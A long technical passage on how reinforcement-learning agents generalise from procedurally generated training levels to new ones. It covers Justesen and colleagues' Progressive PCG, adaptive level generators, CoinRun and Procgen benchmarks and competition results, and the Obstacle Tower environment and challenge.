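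In Solarfox, the agent trained at difficulty 1 transferred well, earning 63 per cent of the maximum on hard generated levels and 62 per cent on human-designed ones. This result comes from a single training run, and the Progressive PCG result from only three. The Progressive PCG agent tended to jiggle around its starting position collecting nearby gems. Justesen and colleagues attribute this to the easy generated levels, which have gems near the start, because the agent never reached the hard ones in training.

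In Boulderdash, the agent trained with Progressive PCG scored well on easy levels, but boulders and enemies killed it as soon as they appeared in any number, and the difficulty never got past about 0.2. On the human-designed levels, it averaged slightly less than random play. The agent trained at difficulty 1 from the start did considerably better, though still badly. The generator made easy levels smaller in both Frogs and Boulderdash, which gave the agent early wins to learn from in Frogs but was not enough in Boulderdash. Progressive PCG was the better method only in Zelda and Frogs, the two games in which the agent reached the hardest levels.

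These results come from one learning algorithm and one network design, with few training runs and five human-designed levels per game. They are good evidence that transfer from generated to human-designed levels can fail completely, but much weaker evidence about which games allow transfer.

### Overfitting to a generator

An agent trained on one level can overfit to that level. Justesen and colleagues identified a second kind of overfitting, in which an agent can handle any level its generator makes but not levels from elsewhere. A policy can rely on regularities shared by every generated level, and testing on new level seeds doesn't expose this because the new levels share them too. In Frogs, testing only on generated levels would have given an accurate win rate of 57 per cent on levels the agent had never seen, but would not have measured its performance on human-designed levels.

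To find out how the two kinds of level differ, the team generated 1,000 levels of difficulty 1 for each game and compared them with the human-designed ones as follows:

1. They turned each level into a long list of zeros and ones, recording for every position whether it held each type of tile.
2. They reduced each list to two numbers by principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the data vary most. Every level then became a point on a flat map.
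3. They ran a clustering algorithm, DBSCAN, which groups points in densely populated areas and marks isolated points as outliers.

In Solarfox, the human-designed levels fell into two of the three clusters of generated levels. In Zelda, all the levels formed a single cluster with no outliers. The Frogs levels split into 19 clusters, and human-designed level 4 was the most distant outlier. It has a river in the starting row, which the generator never produces. In Boulderdash, every human-designed level was a distant outlier, probably because people drew regular open spaces while the generator made irregular caves.

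The maps can show that a generator leaves something out, such as the river, but they predict transfer poorly. Levels 0 to 3 of Frogs lay near one of the generated clusters, yet the agent never won on them, and Justesen and colleagues say they don't fully understand why. Scores also fell more in Zelda than in Boulderdash, although Zelda's human-designed levels looked more like the generated ones. For agents trained at difficulty 1, the share of the maximum score fell from 64 to 17 per cent in Zelda and from 28 to 14 per cent in Boulderdash. The comparison counts the tiles that differ, so it can miss changes that matter to the agent. Moving one wall may change very few tiles but block the only route the agent knows.

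### Testing on levels from another source

Agents should be tested both on new levels from the training generator and on levels from another source. If an agent fails on new levels from the generator, it has not learned to handle the range of levels the generator produces, either because it memorised its training levels or because it plays badly. If it succeeds on those levels but fails on the ones from the other source, more levels from the same generator are unlikely to help, and the generator needs changing.

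The outside levels should be as independent of the generator as possible. Justesen and colleagues designed their generators after studying the human-designed levels, which should have made transfer easier and makes the failure in Frogs more striking. It also matters whether the generator could have made the outside levels. In Kinetix, the set of physics puzzles described earlier, it could have made all 74 hand-designed levels. The agents that Matthews and colleagues trained there solved most of the small hand-designed levels zero-shot and fewer of the medium-sized ones, and they improved only slowly on the large ones. Those levels test whether an agent can handle arrangements that a random generator would rarely produce. The river in Frogs is a harder test, because the generator could not have produced it at all.

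Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, object that hand-designed test levels are arbitrary and that a good score on them may not represent performance in general. They propose sampling 10,000 solvable levels from the generator, running the agent ten times on each, and selecting a fixed percentage on which it did worst. The agent then plays those levels again, and its score is its average success rate in this second round, so levels that looked hard through bad luck don't distort the result. This is a good way to find rare failures that an average would hide. But all 10,000 levels come from the generator, so the test cannot detect whether the agent depends on something that all generated levels share. A thorough evaluation would therefore include both this test and hand-designed levels.

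Some researchers have no level generator. *Evaluating Generalisation in General Video Game Playing* (2020) points out that producing thousands of levels may be infeasible in real applications and studies zero-shot transfer from at most two of a game's existing levels.

### Generators that learn and adapt

Progressive PCG adjusts one number in a hand-written generator, whereas in later methods the generator itself learns. One of these, PAIRED, trains a second agent to build levels, and *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a version that begins with an empty five-by-five grid. The builder makes ten placements, each a wall, lava, a monster or a locked door, and then positions the goal and the player. It earns reward for the player's regret, the difference between the best possible return on the level and the player's actual return. An impossible level earns it nothing, because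 even a perfect player would fail.

Regret usually can't be computed because nobody knows the best possible return, so practical methods approximate it. Rutherford and colleagues found that in their robot-navigation task, two common approximations didn't track regret well and often favoured levels the agent had already mastered. They got better results by choosing levels with a high value of *p* × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the agent's success rate. That value is highest when *p* is one half, which is also the win rate that Progressive PCG steers towards.

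An adaptive generator can also drift away from the levels that matter. Garcin, Doran and colleagues (2024), in *DRED*, built grid mazes in which moss tends to grow near the goal and lava tends to lie far from it. The agent sees only its immediate surroundings, so it has to learn to follow the moss. Generators that ignored this pattern produced many levels in which moss was no guide. Their agents had small generalisation gaps, but only because they scored badly on the original training levels as well as on the test levels. Garcin and colleagues therefore propose a second measure:

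shift gap = average return on levels as the adaptive method samples them − average return on the original training levels

A large shift gap means that the agent has become good at the levels the method chose but not at the original ones. To reduce this gap, they tested a generator that learned from 512 sample levels what such mazes look like. With it, agents achieved 1.2 times the return of the next best method on held-out levels.

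Learned generators can also produce levels with little variety. *Learning to Generate Levels From Nothing* (2020) trained a generator for the GVG-AI version of Zelda, and after 50 million frames it produced mostly open, very easy levels that tended towards a single design. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SPADE*, found a similar problem in a language model that writes its own training environments as computer programs. The variety of its environments measured 0.04 on a scale with a maximum of 1, compared with 0.68 when the model drew on outside documents.

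Another way to get variety is to use more generators. In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) trained language models on problems such as sorting a list or solving a Sudoku, with a separate generator for each type of problem. Like Progressive PCG, their method starts at difficulty 0, but it raises the difficulty only when the model gets at least 90 per cent of the hardest current problems right. Increasing the number of generators from 1 to 4, 16 and then 256 steadily improved performance on 50 types of problem the models had not trained on. A single generator could already supply unlimited problems, so the improvement must have come from the variety of types.

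Language-model agents show an equally clear difference between generated and outside tests. In *Endless Terminals*, Gandhi, Garg and colleagues (2026) generated 3,255 tasks that an agent solves by typing commands into a computer terminal. Training raised one model's success rate from 10.7 to 53.3 per cent on held-out generated tasks, but only from 2.2 to 3.4 per cent on TerminalBench 2.0, a benchmark written by people. Difficulty probably explains part of the difference, because the team discarded every generated task that a stronger model couldn't solve in 16 attempts. Liu and colleagues found that gains on outside benchmarks were larger where the tasks resembled the generated ones. Their largest model gained 13.9 points on the benchmark most like its training environments, and 5.7 and 3.6 points on two others.

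Agents can also transfer well when engineers build the generated environments to match a particular target. *GUI-GENESIS* (2026) trained agents on synthetic copies of real apps. The best agent completed 48.99 per cent of its test tasks in the synthetic apps and 42.28 per cent in the real ones, slightly more than the 40.94 per cent for an agent trained in real apps.

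## Choosing how many training levels to use: CoinRun and Procgen

Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI wrote CoinRun, a platform game with a level generator, to find out how many levels an agent must practise on before it copes with new ones. The Sonic benchmark could not show this because it has only 47 training levels, nor could the experiments of Justesen and colleagues, which supplied a new level in every episode. Cobbe and colleagues trained otherwise identical agents on training sets of different sizes.

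### CoinRun

The player starts at the far left of a CoinRun level and has to reach a single coin at the far right. Stationary and moving obstacles lie in between, and touching one kills the player. The only reward is a fixed amount for collecting the coin, so an agent's average return depends only on how often it gets the coin. An episode ends when the player collects the coin, dies or reaches 1,000 timesteps. The generator randomly picks one of three difficulties for each level, which influences the number of sections, their length and height, and the frequency of obstacles.

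The team deliberately kept the game simple. Given enough levels and training time, PPO learns to finish nearly all of them, so a poor score on new levels is a sign of poor transfer rather than of a game too hard for the algorithm.

Eight of the training sets held between 100 and 16,000 levels. The ninth was unlimited. The generator drew a new seed for every episode, and the agent played about 2 million different levels. Each agent trained for 256 million timesteps. The team then froze its network and averaged its results over 10,000 episodes, once on levels from its training set and once on new levels from the same generator. They tested two networks, the small three-layer one that DQN had used and a deeper one called IMPALA. They ran the experiment five times for each network, with new training sets each time. The table gives the percentage of levels on which the agent got the coin.

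| Training levels | Small network, training | Small network, held-out | IMPALA, training | IMPALA, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 8,000 | 88.9 | 84.0 | 98.1 | 97.3 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

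When trained on 100 levels, both agents finish almost all of those levels but only two-thirds of new ones. Cobbe and colleagues found that the small network overfits substantially when trained on fewer than 4,000 levels. Even with 16,000, its success rate is 1.7 percentage points lower on new levels than on training levels.

Here too, the gap alone doesn't show which agent is better. The small network trained on 16,000 levels has a gap of less than 2 points, but it finishes fewer new levels than IMPALA trained on 2,000. A better network can therefore make up for having fewer training levels, but only to a point, since the two networks do equally badly with 100 levels.

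### What helped agents trained on 500 levels

The team next fixed the training set at 500 levels, where IMPALA's gap was 19 points, and tried several remedies for overfitting. The first four are standard in fields such as image recognition:

- L2 regularisation adds a penalty for large weights in the network.
- Dropout switches off a random share of the network's units at each training step. A share of 10 per cent worked best.
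- Data augmentation alters the images the agent trains on. Here, it covered random rectangles of the screen with random colours.
- Batch normalisation rescales the signals inside the network, using the average and spread of the current batch of data.
- Added randomness took two forms. In one, the environment sometimes replaced the agent's action with a random one. In the other, the team raised PPO's entropy bonus, which rewards the agent for keeping its choice of actions varied.

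All of these improved the results on new levels. Dropout helped less than L2 regularisation, even though the agents with dropout trained for twice as long. Combining L2 regularisation, data augmentation and batch normalisation was only slightly better than using the best of them alone, which suggests that they correct much the same problem. Added randomness helped most, but those runs also lasted 512 million timesteps instead of the usual 256 million, so comparisons with the other methods are not quite even. The team had little success combining the two forms of randomness with the other methods.

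Adding randomness to the environment is a weak test of whether an agent has learned to play, as the Atari results showed, but here it was useful in training. Cobbe and colleagues expect it to help less in games that are already unpredictable.

A larger version of IMPALA did even better. It had five residual blocks (groups of layers with a shortcut around them) instead of three, and twice as many channels in each layer. The team saw diminishing returns beyond that size.

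### The number of levels needed varies by game

Cobbe and colleagues repeated the experiment on two other games, using the IMPALA network with an added memory. In RandomMazes, the agent must find its way out of a maze while seeing only the nine-by-nine patch of cells around it. After training on 1,000 mazes, the agent succeeded 92 per cent of the time on those mazes and 68 per cent of the time on new ones. With 16,000 mazes, the rates were 99 and 87 per cent, and the gap closed only at about 128,000 mazes. In CoinRun, the same network without the memory needed between 4,000 and 8,000 levels to reduce the gap to about one percentage point.

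The other game, CoinRun-Platforms, scatters several coins across a larger level, and the agent has to explore to find them all. The average score on new levels rose steadily, from 2.2 after training on 100 levels to 15.9 with an unlimited supply. The score on the training levels instead fell from 14.0 with 100 levels to 10.4 with 1,600, then rose to 16.0 with an unlimited supply.

In most machine learning, the training score falls as the training set grows, because a larger set is harder to fit. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the rise in their agents' training scores to the mix of easy and hard levels that a generator produces. A large set contains levels of every difficulty, and what the agent learns on the easier ones helps it with the harder ones. This happens only if skills carry over from one training level to another, so a training score that rises with the number of levels is a sign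 of transfer.

### Procgen's 16 games and two protocols

Two or three games are too few to support general conclusions about learning algorithms. Cobbe and colleagues therefore built Procgen, a suite of 16 games with a level generator for each. One of the games is a harder version of CoinRun. It omits the two small squares that showed the player's speed on screen in the original.

The other games include Maze, in which a mouse looks for cheese, and Heist, in which a thief must collect coloured keys to open the locks around a gem. In BigFish, the player grows by eating smaller fish. Justesen and colleagues' work directly inspired Miner and Leaper, which resemble Boulderdash and Frogs. All 16 games use 64-by-64-pixel images and the same 15 actions. The generators control the layout, the position and timing of objects, and the choice of artwork and backgrounds. An agent trains on one game at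 a time, so Procgen tests transfer between levels of a game, not between games.

The standard test of generalisation uses the hard setting, with 500 training levels and 200 million timesteps per game. Agents are then tested zero-shot on levels drawn from everything the generator can make. One run on one game takes about 24 hours on a graphics processor. Researchers with less computing power can use the easy setting, which has simpler levels and trains on 200 of them for 25 million timesteps. This takes about three hours.

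Cobbe and colleagues chose 500 levels because held-out scores begin to improve at around that number. In the CoinRun table, IMPALA leads the small network on new levels by practically nothing after training on 100 levels, by 10 points with 500, by 18 with 4,000 and by 8 with an unlimited supply. A researcher who compared the two networks on 100 levels would have concluded that the choice of network made no difference. Anyone who only wants an agent that plays well is best off training on as many levels as the generator can supply, but a comparison of learning methods needs a number at which some methods transfer and others don't. That number differs between games, so a fixed 500 will separate methods better in some Procgen games than in others.

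### Normalised return

A perfect game of BigFish is worth 40 points and a perfect game of Maze is worth 10, so averaging the raw returns would give BigFish far more influence. Procgen rescales each game's return before averaging:

normalised return = (*R* − *R*min) / (*R*max − *R*min)

*R* is the agent's average return in the game. *R*min is the return of a policy trained with the screen blanked out, which is the score an agent can earn without seeing the game. *R*max is the best achievable return. In 11 games, it follows from the rules. For three others, Cobbe and colleagues generated many levels and averaged the highest reward available in each. For StarPilot and FruitBot, they used PPO's score after 8 billion timesteps, when its play looked nearly perfect.

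In the easy version of Maze, *R*min is 5 and *R*max is 10. An agent that finds the cheese in 80 per cent of mazes has an average return of 8:

normalised return = (8 − 5) / (10 − 5) = 0.6

A score of 0 in this game therefore means that the agent finds the cheese half the time. CoinRun has the same two constants. If they also applied to the original version, the 66.8 per cent that the small network achieved after training on 100 levels would become a score of 0.34, which better shows how little that agent had learned.

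Scores can also be negative. Later papers often describe 0 as the score of an agent that acts at random, but *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (2026) tested such agents and found that they usually score below 0.

### Scores against the number of levels in Procgen

For each game, Cobbe and colleagues trained PPO agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. The agents overfitted strongly to small sets in almost every game, and closing the gap between their performance on training levels and on unseen levels took as many as 10,000 training levels. In some games the gap at 500 levels was small only because the agents played badly on the training levels too.

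In many of the games, training scores again rose once the training set was large enough. Another experiment supports the explanation that varied levels make a game easier to learn. In each of eight games, the team chose one very hard level and trained PPO only on that level. After 200 million timesteps, the average return was 0 in all eight. An agent almost never reaches a reward by chance on such a level, whereas a varied set includes levels easy enough to finish by luck.

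Larger networks also helped on Procgen. The team tested the small DQN network and three versions of IMPALA, the second and third with two and four times as many channels per layer as the first. Each increase in size sped up learning and raised scores on new levels, although some games benefited much more than others. The DQN network, which had at least learned to play CoinRun, almost completely failed to train on Procgen.

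With unlimited training levels, PPO was much more consistent across the 16 games than Rainbow, which beat PPO in several games but did very badly in some others. On Sonic, Rainbow had clearly beaten PPO when both learned each test level from scratch, so a ranking of algorithms from one benchmark may not hold on another.

### Training on a fixed sequence of levels

An Atari game presents its challenges in the same order every time, and an agent sees the later ones only if it survives the earlier ones. Cobbe and colleagues imitated this arrangement in Procgen, using the easy setting:

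1. Each episode began on the same first level.
2. An agent that finished a level moved on to the next one in a fixed order.
3. A single failure ended the episode, and the next episode began again on the first level.
4. In the test, the levels came in a random order, and all the other rules stayed the same.

In most of the games, the agents became competent on the first several levels of the sequence but learned almost nothing about the game's levels in general. The test showed this, whereas someone following only the training score would have thought the agents were learning to play.

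The small number of levels probably caused more of the problem than the fixed order did. The agents rarely got past the 20th level, and they practised most on the first few because every episode started there. Their effective training set was therefore much smaller than the 100 levels that had already led to heavy overfitting. The experiment shows that an agent's score on a fixed sequence would rise steadily whether or not it had learned anything that transfers, but it doesn't prove that any particular Atari agent memorised its game.

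### The 2020 competition

A competition at NeurIPS 2020, a large machine-learning conference, tested how much a method could improve on PPO with few levels and little practice. Mohanty, Kolobov and colleagues (2021) report in *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* that 545 people registered and ten teams reached the final.

Teams submitted training code, which the organisers ran. For each game, the code could use 200 levels, 8 million timesteps and two hours on one graphics processor. The organisers then tested the resulting agent on 1,000 randomly sampled levels. They used the 16 public games and four others that they had written for the competition and kept secret. Because agents trained on 200 levels of each secret game before the test, these games tested whether a training method worked on games its designers had never seen, not whether a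 trained agent could play an unfamiliar game.

A second track had the same time limits but no limit on the number of training levels. The table gives the average normalised return over all 20 games for four of the finalists and the organisers' PPO baseline.

| Entry | 200 training levels | Unlimited training levels |
|---|---|---|
| TRI | 0.608 | 0.768 |
| MSRL | 0.529 | 0.670 |
| Joao Schapke | 0.445 | 0.734 |
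| three_thirds | 0.369 | 0.692 |
| Baseline (PPO) | 0.200 | 0.370 |

With 200 levels, the winner scored three times as much as the baseline. The team rankings also differed between the two tracks. Schapke came second with unlimited levels and eighth with 200, while MSRL came seventh with unlimited levels and second with 200. Teams could enter different code in each track, but the difference in rankings still suggests that learning quickly and learning something that transfers are partly separate abilities.

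TRI used Phasic Policy Gradient, an extension of PPO that partly separates training the policy from training the estimate of future reward. The team also shifted the training images by random amounts, rescaled the rewards and tuned the algorithm's settings. MSRL kept ordinary PPO and relied on L2 regularisation, a bigger network and a thorough search for good settings. Data augmentation, batch normalisation and dropout did not help in its tests, although all three had helped in CoinRun. Much of the baseline's weakness evidently came from a lack of tuning, so a new method that beats an untuned PPO may do so because its own settings were tuned more carefully.

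There are two reasons to be cautious about the final score. The organisers ran each entry three times and kept the best result, which favours methods whose results vary a lot from run to run. An entry with trials of 0.50, 0.53 and 0.56, for example, would have received 0.56 although its average was 0.53. The winner's lead of 0.08 is probably too large for this to explain, but second and third place were only 0.01 apart. The four secret games also count for only a fifth of the score, and teams could tune their methods on the other 16.

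### Results from 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use Procgen regularly, and some of the clearest recent gains come from changing the network. The IMPALA network flattens the output of its image-processing layers into one long list of numbers and feeds it into a single very large layer. Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues (2025), in *Impoola*, replaced the flattened list with each feature's average over the whole image. They got the idea when a programming mistake removed most of the large layer and the agent still played well.

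Averaging makes the network less sensitive to exactly where on the screen something appears. With the easy protocol, the largest Impoola network scored 17 per cent higher than IMPALA on held-out levels, with 35 per cent fewer parameters. The gains were greatest in games where the view doesn't follow the player. One finalist in the 2020 competition had already found that average pooling improved performance.

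The highest recent held-out score across all 16 games with the original constants appears to be 0.674. Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues (2026) reached it in *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* by training a wide Impoola network on 200 easy levels for 25 million timesteps, using images of 112 by 112 pixels. These images show no more of the level than the standard 64 by 64 images, but small and distant objects are easier to see in them. A narrower Impoola network scored about 0.57 at the standard resolution, and IMPALA's best score at any resolution was 0.527.

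Most of these agents scored about 0.9 on the training levels. The best network still had a gap of 0.23, so there is much more room for improvement on new levels than on the training levels.

The 0.674 figure is an interquartile mean, which leaves out the top and bottom quarters of the results and averages the rest. The bottom quarter can be four of the 16 games, so an agent could fail in all four without lowering its score. Cobbe and colleagues had recommended the ordinary mean.

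Some games remain close to unsolved with 200 levels. Horsch, Engwegen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization*, trained a network to base each decision on a small part of the screen. The network divides the image into patches and learns which connections between them to cut, with a penalty that pushes it towards keeping only 5 per cent of the possible paths from image to decision. They compared it with an ordinary PPO network on ten games. The table converts their results for five of these games to normalised returns, using the easy constants.

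| Game | Ordinary network, training | Ordinary network, held-out | Sparse attention, training | Sparse attention, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FruitBot | 0.96 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| CoinRun | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| Dodgeball | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Heist | 0.60 | −0.23 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Maze | 0.85 | −0.06 | 0.95 | 0.08 |

Ignoring everything except the player's immediate surroundings helps a lot in Dodgeball, where the player mostly needs to watch that area. It helps little in Maze, because the route to the cheese can depend on almost any wall. The ordinary network found the cheese in more than nine out of ten training mazes, but on new mazes it did slightly worse than a policy trained without seeing the screen. The RandomMazes results suggest that more levels would help, since agents there learned to solve new mazes after training on tens of thousands.

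Two other recent methods change how the agent trains. PPO uses a second network, the critic, to predict how much reward will follow from the current screen, and reinforces actions that turn out better than predicted. Similar screens can lead to very different returns on different levels, so one prediction may be too low for an easy level and too high for a hard one. PPO may then reinforce poor actions on the easy level and discourage good ones on the hard level. In *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2026) gave the number of the current training level to the critic but not to the policy, so the policy can still play levels that have no number. The better of their two designs raised the combined score on 600 unseen levels per game by 40.8 per cent over their own baseline.

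Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, penalised complicated policies directly. Their method blends two game screens in varying proportions and fits a polynomial to the resulting changes in the network's output. The penalty grows with the contribution of the polynomial's high-degree terms. In tests on four games with 500 hard training levels, the penalty raised final scores on new levels in three games and sped up learning in the fourth.

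It is hard to rank these methods, because few papers follow the same protocol:

- *A Dual-Agent Adversarial Framework for Robust Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses eight of the hard games and 50 million timesteps, a quarter of the recommended number.
- *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) divides each score by PPO's score in the same game, so that 1 means "as good as PPO".
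- The *Impoola* paper trains on 1,000 hard levels instead of 500, and its 2026 successor gives both numbers.

Even papers that follow the same protocol can report different baseline scores. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared a more stable relative of DQN with PPO on 200 easy levels. The new method had an interquartile mean of 0.39, compared with 0.27 for PPO. Trumpp and colleagues (2026) reported 0.527 on the same measure for PPO with a widened IMPALA network, using the same number of levels and timesteps. The gap between the two PPO scores is more than twice the improvement that Chen and colleagues report. A claim of progress on Procgen is therefore most convincing when the same team has run and tuned both methods and reports the score for each game.

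### What a Procgen score leaves out

A good held-out score on Procgen shows that an agent can play new levels from the same generator as its training levels. Justesen and colleagues' agent could also play new generated levels in Frogs, but it never won on a level designed by a person. Procgen has no second source of levels, so it cannot detect this kind of failure.

The standard protocol also gives the agent no practice on the new levels, so the protocol would not measure the kind of benefit that joint training brought in Sonic. By default, the games require little or no memory. Six or seven have variants that require it, with larger levels or a restricted view, but the standard test does not include them.

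The coin in CoinRun is always at the far right, so an agent that has learned to run right scores the same as one that has learned to seek the coin. Their scores differ only when the coin is moved.

A new level seed changes the layout, objects and artwork together, so the score can't show which change caused an agent to fail on a new level. Training and test levels also take their artwork from the same collection, and an agent may have seen most of it after a few hundred levels. Procgen is therefore a weak test of how an agent would cope with a level in an unfamiliar style.

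## Holding out a visual style as well as layouts: Obstacle Tower

Obstacle Tower, unlike Procgen, tests agents in a visual style they have not trained in. Juliani and colleagues, most of them at the games-software company Unity Technologies, built the environment from scratch. One reason was that old console games are predictable, according to *Obstacle Tower Challenge is live*, Unity's announcement of a contest based on the environment.

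### The tower and its rules

The player starts on floor 0 of a three-dimensional tower and tries to climb as high as possible. Version 1.0, which Juliani and colleagues used in their experiments, has 25 floors, and later versions have 100. Each floor has several connected rooms, and the last room contains stairs to the next floor. The rooms may contain obstacles, enemies, keys to locked doors, or puzzles in which the player pushes a block to a target. Locked doors first appear on floor 5 and block puzzles on floor 10.

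An episode ends when the player falls into a pit, touches an enemy, runs out of time or reaches the top. Finishing a floor or collecting a blue orb adds time, so the player has to judge which orbs are worth a detour.

The agent receives a colour image of the scene, the number of keys it holds and the time left. It can combine moving, turning the camera and jumping in 54 ways. The basic reward is one point for each finished floor. A denser version adds 0.1 for opening a door, solving a puzzle or picking up a key. Juliani and colleagues used the dense version because their agents made no significant progress with the basic one.

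### How the generator builds a floor

The generator first decides what the player must do on a floor, and only then where the rooms go. In *The Obstacle Tower*, an earlier workshop paper, Juliani, Khalifa and colleagues describe the process in detail:

1. The generator draws a mission graph, a diagram of the rooms and the order in which the player can reach them. It begins with a start room connected to an exit and adds rooms by applying up to eight rules. A recipe sets the order of the rules and lets some of them repeat at random. Higher floors use recipes that produce more complicated graphs.
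2. It places the rooms on a grid, one by one, and walls off any connection that is not in the graph. If the rooms don't fit, it starts again.
3. It fills each room from a template, a small grid of characters. A character stands either for a particular object or for a category from which the generator picks one at random.
4. It chooses one of five visual styles (Ancient, Moorish, Industrial, Modern or Future) and sets the direction, strength and colour of the light.

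Each room in the graph has an access level, which is the number of locks or puzzles the player must pass to get there. Suppose the generator applies the key-and-lock rule to the start and the exit, which both begin at level 0. The rule inserts a locked room between them and raises that room and the exit to level 1. It also adds a room with the key at level 0, so the player can always get the key without passing the lock. If the generator then applies the puzzle rule to the locked room and the exit, it inserts a puzzle room between them and raises the exit to level 2. To finish this floor, the player must fetch the key, unlock the door, solve the puzzle and take the stairs.

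### Weak and strong generalisation

Juliani and colleagues define three tests. In the "no generalisation" test, the agent plays the single tower it trained on. For weak generalisation, it trains on 100 towers and then plays five others that the same generator built from different seeds. For strong generalisation, those five towers also appear in a new visual style. The agent trains in the Ancient and Moorish styles and is tested in the Industrial style. Styles differ in object shapes as well as colours and textures. The floor plans still come from the same rules, so "strong" here refers only to a change of appearance.

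The team trained PPO and Rainbow with the standard settings for Atari games, for 20 million steps on either one tower or 100. They also tested 15 Unity employees, who had five minutes to practise. The table shows the average number of floors solved.

| Player | One fixed tower | New towers | New towers in a new style |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, trained on one tower | 5.0 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| PPO, trained on 100 towers | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
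| Rainbow, trained on one tower | 7.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Rainbow, trained on 100 towers | 4.8 | 3.4 | 0.8 |
| People | 15.2 | 15.6 | 9.3 |

Training on 100 towers instead of one lowered Rainbow's score on the fixed tower but more than tripled its score on new ones. PPO learned very little from its 100 towers.

In the new style, every agent completed less than one floor on average, so the agents must often have failed on floor 0, which has no locked doors or block puzzles. The results don't include a comparison with an agent that acts at random, so they don't show whether any learned behaviour carried over to the new style.

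The agents may also have trained on less variety than the definition of the test suggests. Pleines, Jitsev and colleagues (2020) explain in *Obstacle Tower Without Human Demonstrations* that a standard tower uses only the Ancient style until floor 10. If version 1.0 already worked this way, agents that never reached floor 10 had trained in a single style and had little opportunity to learn which parts of a scene can change.

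The new style also made the game harder for people, though much less so. The number of floors solved is hard to compare directly, because one failure ends the climb. Suppose, as a simplification, that a player has the same probability *q* of finishing every floor. In a very tall tower,

average number of floors solved = *q* / (1 − *q*)

By this formula, people's success rate per floor fell from about 94 to 90 per cent when the style changed, while the rate for Rainbow trained on 100 towers fell from 77 to 44 per cent. These figures are rough, because floors get harder as the player climbs. People could also keep learning during the test, which probably explains why they did better on new towers than they had during practice.

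### The locked doors on floor 5

All the agents averaged fewer than five floors on new towers. Juliani and colleagues found that agents trained on 100 towers could not cope with the locked doors that begin on floor 5, and suggested that a lack of long-term memory might be why. A player who reaches a locked door has to find the key elsewhere and return, but a policy that receives only the last few images has no record of where the door was or which rooms it has already searched. Rainbow could get further on the one tower it had trained on, probably by memorising the route to the key and the door.

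Pleines and colleagues examined the problem more closely with a PPO agent that saw only the current image and the two before it. The agent reached floor 5 quickly in training, made no progress for about the same length of time, and then slowly improved. It trained for at least 400 million steps, compared with 20 million in the original experiments. By the end, it often got through locked doors, but usually by wandering through every accessible room until it happened to pick up the key.

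So an agent can pass floor 5 without memory, though not efficiently. A lack of memory doesn't explain all of the agent's mistakes, either. It kept trying to walk through locked doors without a key, even though one of its inputs indicated whether it had one. Pleines and colleagues suspect that this input had too little influence because the network combined it with 3,136 values from the image. The agent also sometimes walked past a key in plain view. Neither team compared the same agent with and without memory, which would test the memory explanation directly.

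### The Obstacle Tower Challenge

Unity opened a public contest in February 2019. Teams could train their agents on 100 towers, and Unity tested the agents on five hidden ones. According to Unity's *Obstacle Tower Challenge round 2 begins today*, more than 350 teams entered the first round, and a team had to average at least five floors on unseen towers to qualify for the second. Of the 44 teams that qualified, 33 averaged fewer than six floors, so most reached the first locked doors but got little further.

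For the second round, Unity extended the tower from 25 to 100 floors. It published the final results in *Announcing Obstacle Tower Challenge winners and open source release*.

| Entry | Average floors solved | Main methods |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Nichol | 19.4 | Human demonstrations, object recognition, modified PPO |
| Compscience.org | 16.0 | PPO with fewer actions and a reshaped reward |
| Songbin Choi | 13.2 | PPO with memory and human demonstrations |
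| Joe Booth | 10.8 | PPO with memory and human demonstrations |
| Doug Meng | 10.0 | A modified version of the IMPALA algorithm |
| UEFDL | 10.0 | A2C with memory, using separate networks for lower and higher floors |

Nichol, the lead author of the Sonic benchmark, trained the winning agent in three stages:

1. He trained a classifier to recognise objects such as boxes and doors. It gave the agent a record of what it had seen over the last 50 timesteps, which served as a short-term memory.
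2. He trained a policy to imitate recordings of people playing.
3. He improved this policy with PPO, but replaced PPO's bonus for varied actions with a penalty for straying too far from the imitation policy, so the agent explored by doing roughly what a person might do.

The Compscience.org team trained its agent for 10 billion steps. For some important floors, the team concentrated practice on the towers where the agent did neither well nor badly, much as Progressive PCG does.

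The block puzzle on floor 10 stopped several of the other finalists. UEFDL's networks for the higher floors never learned to solve it, so the team left those networks out. In *I Placed 4th in my First AI Competition*, Booth (2019) says his agent mastered floors 0 to 9 but never fully mastered floor 10.

The results also cast doubt on the original ranking of the algorithms. Juliani and colleagues had suggested that Rainbow transferred better than PPO because it learns from a wider range of past experience. But the top four entries all used PPO, and Meng could not consistently get Rainbow past floor 7. PPO's poor results in the original experiments probably had more to do with short training and settings chosen for Atari.

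Nichol's score of 19.4 floors was higher than the roughly 15 that people managed after five minutes' practice, although they played the shorter, 25-floor version. Unity described his score as similar to that of experienced players. That seems too generous, since a later revision of *Unity* (2018), a paper on the company's software for training agents, reports that expert players solve about 50 floors on average.

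The contest tested only weak generalisation. Unity left out the strong test because its own agents had performed "catastrophically" on it. The winning scores therefore show that agents could cope with new layouts, but don't measure how well they would handle new styles.

### Later results

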